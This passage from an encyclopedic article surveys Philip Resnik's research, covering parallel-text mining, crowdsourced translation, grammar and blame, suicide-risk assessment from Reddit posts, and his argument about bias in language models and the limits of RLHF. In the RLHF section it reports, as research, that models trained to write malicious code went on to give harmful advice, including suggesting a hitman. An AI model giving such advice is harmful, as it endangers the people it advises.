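| Trained on a hand-made treebank | – | 64.3% |

The Spanish parser did better when trained on 20,000 filtered trees than on 98,000 unfiltered ones, and it slightly outperformed the commercial product. The Chinese parser was less impressive, doing about as well as one trained on 2,000 hand-marked sentences and scoring less than ten points above the left-to-right method with the same rules. Training parsers this way saved a lot of annotation, but still required someone who knew the grammar of the second language.

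### Hiero and MonoTrans2

David Chiang's translation system Hiero learned structure from parallel text without a parser for either language. Many statistical systems of the time joined memorized phrases and had trouble when the two languages ordered them differently. Hiero's phrases could contain gaps, so from Chinese and English text it could learn that "yu X you Y" corresponds to "have Y with X", where X and Y are themselves phrases. This rule turns "yu Beihan you bangjiao", literally "with North Korea have diplomatic relations", into "have diplomatic relations with North Korea". The phrases that fill the gaps can have gaps of their own, so a few rules can rearrange a long sentence.

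Resnik also worked on getting good translations from people who speak only one language. Chang Hu's dissertation, *Crowdsourced Monolingual Translation*, describes a method in which speakers of the source language and speakers of the target language exchange text through machine translation. Hu, Bederson and colleagues (2011) tested the second version, MonoTrans2, on children's books. Two bilingual evaluators both gave top marks for fluency and accuracy to 10% of the sentences from Google Translate and 68% of those from MonoTrans2.

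The books were a practical choice because the International Children's Digital Library had 4,000 books in 60 languages, according to the project page, UMIACS's *CDI*, and few people can translate between most pairs of those languages. Hu, Resnik and colleagues also tried the system on emergency text messages in Haitian Creole (*The Value of Monolingual Crowdsourcing in a Real-World Translation Scenario*, 2011).

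### Mined text today

Parallel text is still the main training data for systems built specifically to translate, and developers also use it to adapt large language models to translation. The amounts are now much larger. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection built from 4.5 petabytes of Web data, 3.7 of them from the Internet Archive. This data yielded 1.28 billion sentence pairs between English and 50 other languages, of which 380 million remained after filtering and removing duplicates. The totals range from 273,000 pairs for Sinhala to 29 million for Finnish. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the next release, which draws on 7.2 petabytes.

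HPLT's software comes from Bitextor, an older program that resembled STRAND. *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) lists text length and tag structure among the features that Bitextor used in 2010 to match pages. The HPLT version removes the markup before it looks for translations, so it can't compare tags. It matches documents, then aligns their sentences, and a model scores how likely each sentence pair is to be a translation. HPLT still uses the Archive, matches whole documents first and checks their content, as Resnik and Smith did, but it has dropped STRAND's central test, which compared the pages' markup.

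HPLT uses tags only to detect and discard pages that a machine has probably translated. In O'Brien, Malik and colleagues' *DocHPLT* (2025), a collection of 124 million document pairs, even a very close match can be suspicious, because if every sentence has exactly one counterpart, a program may have translated the page sentence by sentence. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on these documents substantially improved language models' translations, especially into languages with little data.

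Another common method doesn't need matching documents. As *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) explains, a model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists in any language, and a program pairs the sentences whose lists are closest. This can work poorly for languages with little text in the model's training data, which are often the ones that most need more. The benefit can also be small when a system already has plenty of other text. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, adding mined pairs to a small language model's training data changed four of its average scores by between −0.04 and +0.20 points on a 100-point scale.

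Machine-written text on the Web has also renewed interest in official records. *UPRPRC* (2025) presents a corpus of United Nations documents from 2000 to 2023. Its creators believe it is the largest public parallel corpus verified to contain no AI-generated text.

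## What text reveals about its writers: politics, suicide risk and bias in language models

Writers can word the same content in different ways, and their choices can show what they think or feel, even when they don't intend it. Resnik has studied these signs in political writing and in posts by people who may be suicidal. His argument about language models starts from the same fact, because a program that learns from people's wording can pick up their attitudes along with their grammar.

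### Grammar and responsibility

A toddler who says "My toy broke" instead of "I broke my toy" leaves out who did it. Greene and Resnik (2009), in *More than Words*, compare this with Ronald Reagan's "Mistakes were made", about the Iran-Contra scandal. "Break" can be used this way but "climb" can't, so "The mountain climbed" doesn't mean that someone climbed it. Linguists explain the difference by the verbs' meanings, since breaking a toy changes it and climbing a mountain doesn't. Greene and Resnik took 13 properties of this kind from earlier theories. People consider much the same things when they decide whom to blame, such as whether the subject acted on purpose, whether the object changed and whether the event had a definite end.

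To test the connection, they asked 31 volunteers to read short news stories about killings. Each story made it clear who had killed whom, and came with a headline in one of three forms, such as "Man suffocates 24-year old woman", "Suffocation kills 24-year-old woman" and "24-year-old woman is suffocated". The volunteers rated on a seven-point scale how sympathetic the headline was to the killer. Headlines with the killer as subject got significantly lower ratings than the other two forms.

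Another 18 volunteers rated similar sentences for the 13 properties. Across 24 sentences in the first two forms, sympathy fell as the subject's apparent intention rose, with a correlation of −0.78. Intention, a definite end and the choice of verb together accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in average sympathy. But the question about intention was about the grammatical subject, so for some sentences the volunteers had to rate how likely it was that "the shooting" had chosen to be involved. Those ratings were almost certainly low, so the correlation must partly reflect the difference between the two kinds of headline.

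Greene and Resnik then tried to detect automatically which side of the death penalty debate a writer was on. They collected 596 documents from websites in favor of the death penalty and 596 from websites against it. Their program recorded the grammatical roles of words, for example whether "murder" had an object or "prisoner" was a subject. They trained it on some sites and tested it on others, so it couldn't succeed just by recognizing a site. With the grammar of 14 verbs, nearly all of them about killing, it was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a program that used the same number of common word pairs. With 117 verbs typical of the subject, the figures were 88.1% and 72.0%. In a smaller test, the grammar of 14 common verbs unrelated to killing didn't improve accuracy.

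The method helped less with essays by Israeli and Palestinian writers. The program averaged 95.4% when trained on a website's guest authors and tested on its two editors, against 93.5% for the best earlier system. When the two groups were swapped, it averaged 83.1%, below the earlier system's 85.9%.

Researchers often use topic models, programs that group words into themes, to find out what a large set of political texts is about. In 2021, Alexander Hoyle, Resnik and colleagues found that the usual automatic scores, which are higher for themes whose words often co-occur, can differ between two topic models when human judges see no such difference. Newer models had been getting higher scores, so some of the apparent progress may not have been noticeable to people reading the themes.

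### Suicide risk on Reddit

Resnik had also used topic models on essays by college students. In a 2015 study, a clinician picked out the themes most relevant to depression. One included the words "sleep", "tire", "late" and "class", and another included "hurt", "head" and "stomach". A search for words like "sad" could have missed both themes.

CLPsych, the Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology, brings computational linguists and clinical psychologists together. Philip Resnik and the clinical psychologist Rebecca Resnik helped edit the proceedings of the fifth workshop, in 2018. The workshops also set tasks that teams attempt using the same data. In 2016, teams sorted posts on a peer-support forum into green, amber, red and crisis, to help moderators decide which needed a response. In 2019, 11 teams tried to predict suicide risk from a dataset built at Maryland.

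Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) built their dataset from public Reddit posts up to August 2015, as they describe in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*. They selected 11,129 users who had posted on SuicideWatch, a forum for people who have suicidal thoughts or are worried about someone else, and an equal number who had never posted on a mental health forum. They then chose SuicideWatch users at random and asked people to rate each user's risk from their posts there as none, low, moderate (a genuine possibility of an attempt) or severe (a high risk of an attempt in the near future). Raters based their rating on the user's most worrying post, even if a later one was calmer.

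Four experts in suicide risk rated 245 users. Crowd workers, who are paid for small tasks through a website, rated 865, including those 245. Shing and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts averaged 0.812, just above the usual standard of 0.8, and the crowd workers scored 0.554. Two of the experts had detailed instructions to look for signs such as earlier attempts, isolation or a feeling of being a burden, and their agreement was 0.837. The other two relied on their own training and scored 0.768. With only one pair in each group, the difference may be due as much to the people as to the instructions.

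When the crowd workers were wrong, they mostly overestimated the risk. They rated 51 of the 115 users whom experts had judged to be at moderate risk as severe risk, but rated only two of the 44 severe-risk users as low or no risk.

High agreement means that the experts read the posts in the same way, but it doesn't show that they were right, because the dataset doesn't record who later attempted suicide. Resnik (2022) drew this distinction between ratings and events in *Moving from Individual Predictions to Population Priorities in Suicide Prevention*. He pointed to a system by Glen Coppersmith and colleagues that used actual attempts and detected 90–95% of cases, with false positives of 10–20%.

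Even such a system would flag far more people than clinicians could see. US survey figures imply that about 58 in 10,000 adults attempt suicide in a year. At the better end of Coppersmith's ranges, a system that screened 10,000 adults would flag about 1,050, of whom about 55 would make an attempt. On his next slide, Resnik asked, "Then what?" He quoted a Kentucky pediatrician who was told that a suicidal child would have to wait a month to see a child psychiatrist, and Rebecca Resnik's comment that a month was now "optimistic in the extreme".

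In *A Prioritization Model for Suicidality Risk Assessment*, Shing, Resnik and Oard (2020) ranked people by suicide risk, because a clinician can't tell from a label such as "severe" which of the people who share it to look at first. They also ranked each person's posts. One person at severe risk had written 1,326 posts, and experts had marked two of them as signs of risk.

They judged a ranking by the number of at-risk people a clinician could expect to find before running out of time:

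$$\sum_{k} g_k\, 2^{-T(k)/h}$$

T(k) is the expected time needed to reach the kth person, and h is the time by which half of all clinicians would have stopped. The gain g is zero for anyone not at severe risk. For someone at severe risk, it is the chance that the clinician looks more closely (0.64) times the chance that they then recognize the risk (0.77), or about 0.49. If h is three hours, a person at severe risk who is reached after three hours adds half of this. The best list therefore puts people at severe risk first, starting with those a clinician can assess fastest.

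The test set had 242 people, 42 of them at severe risk. With h at three hours, the new model scored 12.49, compared with 11.70 for a simpler ranking of people with their newest posts read first, a gain of less than one person. Reading order mattered more. The new model's ranking of people scored 9.98 with the oldest posts first and 12.17 with the newest first. Even a perfect list would have scored only 20.39, mainly because the formula assumes that clinicians miss half of the at-risk people they come to, an assumption taken from studies of people searching for documents. The test only simulated clinicians, so their real error rate could be quite different.

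In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, including Resnik, apply ranking to the messages patients send their doctors. They too object that labels don't rank messages that share the same one, and add that doctors disagree about what "urgent" means. Their models compare two messages at a time and choose the one that needs attention first. An inbox of 30 messages has 435 pairs, and each message's place depends on how many comparisons it wins. Training raised small models' inbox-sorting scores by 15 or 16 points. However, most of the urgency labels are indirect, because a language model inferred them from clinicians' replies.

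Under the 2020 paper's time budget, a low rank could mean never being reviewed. The 2026 work doesn't use that budget. Gatto and colleagues expect doctors to get through every message within a few days, so a low rank means a longer wait.

All of this research raises privacy problems. Reddit users post in public, usually under invented names, but the people in the Maryland dataset did not volunteer to have experts rate their risk of suicide. Shing and colleagues replaced usernames with numbers, and other researchers must apply for access. Coppersmith's data came from people who had donated it, which deals with consent much better. Clinical records could supply diagnoses and outcomes, but they are even more private. Resnik, who knew such records from CodeRyte, argued in 2017 that US health privacy law had held research back because its drafters didn't foresee the need for large shared datasets.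 A clinical language task that year used 400 notes and reports, while a widely used collection of company email has 1.2 million messages.

### Three statements about nurses

In the Reddit work, experts decided which signs in the text mattered. A large language model gets no such guidance while it learns to predict words. Resnik built his 2025 argument about the consequences on three statements, all of them statistically true today:

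- Nurses are healthcare workers.
- Nurses tend to wear blue at work.
- Nurses tend to wear dresses on formal occasions.

The first is true by definition. The second happens to be true, and nobody objects if a person or program uses it to guess who is a nurse. The third also happens to be true, but at a party it would often be unacceptable to treat a woman in a dress as more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. A corpus doesn't mark these differences. "Nurse" occurs near "hospital" because of what the word means and near "she" because of who does the job, and a model that predicts words well must learn both patterns. Resnik had already noted in 1995 that word classes derived from how words are distributed in text mix meaning with style and other factors.

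In 2024, an early version of the paper started a debate in the comments on Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*. Philip Taylor asked how an assumption could be inappropriate if the statistics supported it. He argued that at a party of surgeons and nurses, a woman picked at random probably is a nurse. Resnik agreed that this was subtler than claiming to know what is true of an individual, and replied with the example of a bank. He was fairly sure that a bank could not acceptably refuse someone a loan solely because they belonged to a legally protected group, even if that group defaulted more often. The bank would be relying on Pr(default | G), where G is membership of the group, when it could use Pr(default | G, A, B, C), which includes other facts about the applicant.

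This explains what is unfair about the bank's shortcut, but guessing that someone in blue is a nurse also ignores everything else about the person. Resnik said only that the shortcut is acceptable for some groups and not for others. Another reader, Jarek Weckwerth, asked why, and thought nobody could learn such taboos from data alone. That is close to Resnik's view of language models. Resnik kept the party example in the final paper almost word for word.

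The paper's formula for harmful bias also leaves people to decide what is off limits. It uses relative entropy, D, the quantity behind Resnik's selectional preference strength:

$$B_h = \frac{1}{D\big(P(o \mid r_f(a)) \,\|\, P(o \mid r_n(a))\big)}$$

Here o is the output, r_f(a) is the information about the input that the system uses, and r_n(a) is the same information without anything it ought not to use. The formula is inverted as printed in the preprint. If a system ignored gender completely, the two distributions would be identical, so D would be zero and the harmful bias infinite. D without the inverse would fit his description. The slip doesn't affect the main argument, which doesn't use the formula.

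### Why later training may not be enough

Developers try to remove harmful bias after the main training, chiefly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's responses, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the model to score well. In its usual form, RLHF maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D\big(P_{\text{new}} \,\|\, P_{\text{original}}\big)$$

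where r is the predicted rating and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, a model can drift into gibberish that happens to get high predicted ratings. Resnik argues that developers are therefore caught between removing bias and keeping what made the model useful.

The penalty alone doesn't prove Resnik's case, since it limits total change and correcting one bias might require only a small change. He doubts that developers can make such a precise correction, because models learn from long chains of association. "Les Misérables" and "Thermopylae" rarely occur together, but both occur near "outnumbered", which is enough to connect them. A stereotype may rest on countless such links.

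He also cites two experiments. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models given extra training to reduce bias described African Americans in positive terms but still showed prejudice against speakers of their dialect. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious code, and the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, including a suggestion to hire a hitman. The first result supports Resnik directly. The second shows that later training can have unplanned effects, but those effects can also change a model's behavior broadly, which fits less well with the idea that the original training keeps that behavior from changing.

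Models may still learn the difference between the three statements on their own. Their training text includes complaints about stereotypes as well as stereotypes, and Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction when asked. He replies that its answers are weak evidence of what it relies on elsewhere, as Hofmann's results suggest. He concedes that he has no proof that models don't encode the distinction, but suggests that an existing proof about why models state falsehoods might lead to one. He asks anyone who disagrees for a convincing counterargument or for evidence beyond the model's own answers.

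Research on grammar offers some evidence of that sort. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that learning from strings of words doesn't limit a model to facts about strings. Researchers have found hierarchical sentence structure inside models, partly by altering their internals and observing how the output changes. Models learned that structure without labels in the training text, so they might also learn which facts about nurses are true by definition. But grammar nearly always helps to predict the next word, whereas ignoring a stereotype makes prediction worse wherever the writer shared it. A model could therefore represent the distinction but make little use of it when predicting words.

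Resnik proposes that models represent a word's standing meaning separately from what the word conveys in a particular context. The standing meaning is stable, and for "nurse" it has nothing to do with gender. Developers could then forbid certain inferences from using certain kinds of information. He doesn't want to return to writing all meanings by hand, which he says failed in its own way. The proposal would separate the first statement about nurses from the ones about blue clothing and dresses, but people would still have to supply the rule that allows one of those two and forbids the other. Resnik expects them to do so through open ethical reasoning, and admits that the resulting models might be less useful for a time.

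His conclusion covers general-purpose models trained on huge, largely unselected collections of text, and he accepts that it could change if the models do. He also found surprisingly few systematic studies of harm from biased models in the real world rather than in laboratory tests, but he thinks evidence of potential harm should be enough to justify caution, as it is with drugs. In an interview with Maryland Today, *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says*, he said that fundamental change was unlikely because so much money depended on the present approach.

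### Are language models models of people?

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) argues that language models are useful tools for studying the human mind but poor models of it. He was responding to an article in which Futrell and Mahowald called them "model systems" for studying language. His reply appeared that summer in a special issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, along with several other replies from Maryland linguists, according to the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026).

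Resnik uses three levels of explanation from the vision scientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the steps it uses and the physical machinery that carries them out. Language models don't have the machinery of a brain. Futrell and Mahowald expect systems that solve the same hard problem to arrive at similar steps. Resnik answers that sharks and dolphins both hunt prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. He also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become excellent conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains, and he argues that nobody would have reason to expect those brains to work like ours. At the level of the problem, he says, even if a model's behavior matches people's well, researchers must still connect that match to processes a brain could carry out. None of this rules out using a model's word probabilities in theories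 of human reading, as he has done.

In the 2025 paper, Resnik seems to take the opposite view, writing that it would be "shocking" if models that imitate human language so well had not captured important parts of the human process behind it. The two papers are compatible if a model can acquire people's associations, including their prejudices, without using them as a brain does. The argument about bias depends only on the model acquiring those associations. Still, Resnik supported that argument in 2025 by citing research that treats models as evidence about human cognition, the kind of inference he warned against a year later.

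Futrell and Mahowald accept the aliens as a fair comparison and want to study them. They reply that scientists who were dolphins would learn a great deal from a shark whose brain they could examine, even if it hunted by a different method. They also doubt that language divides into separate problems as neatly as Resnik believes, and that division is one of his reasons for not expecting similar methods. The shark example is a good argument for studying language models, but the dolphins would be learning from how the shark differs from them, and Resnik objected to calling the shark a model of a dolphin.
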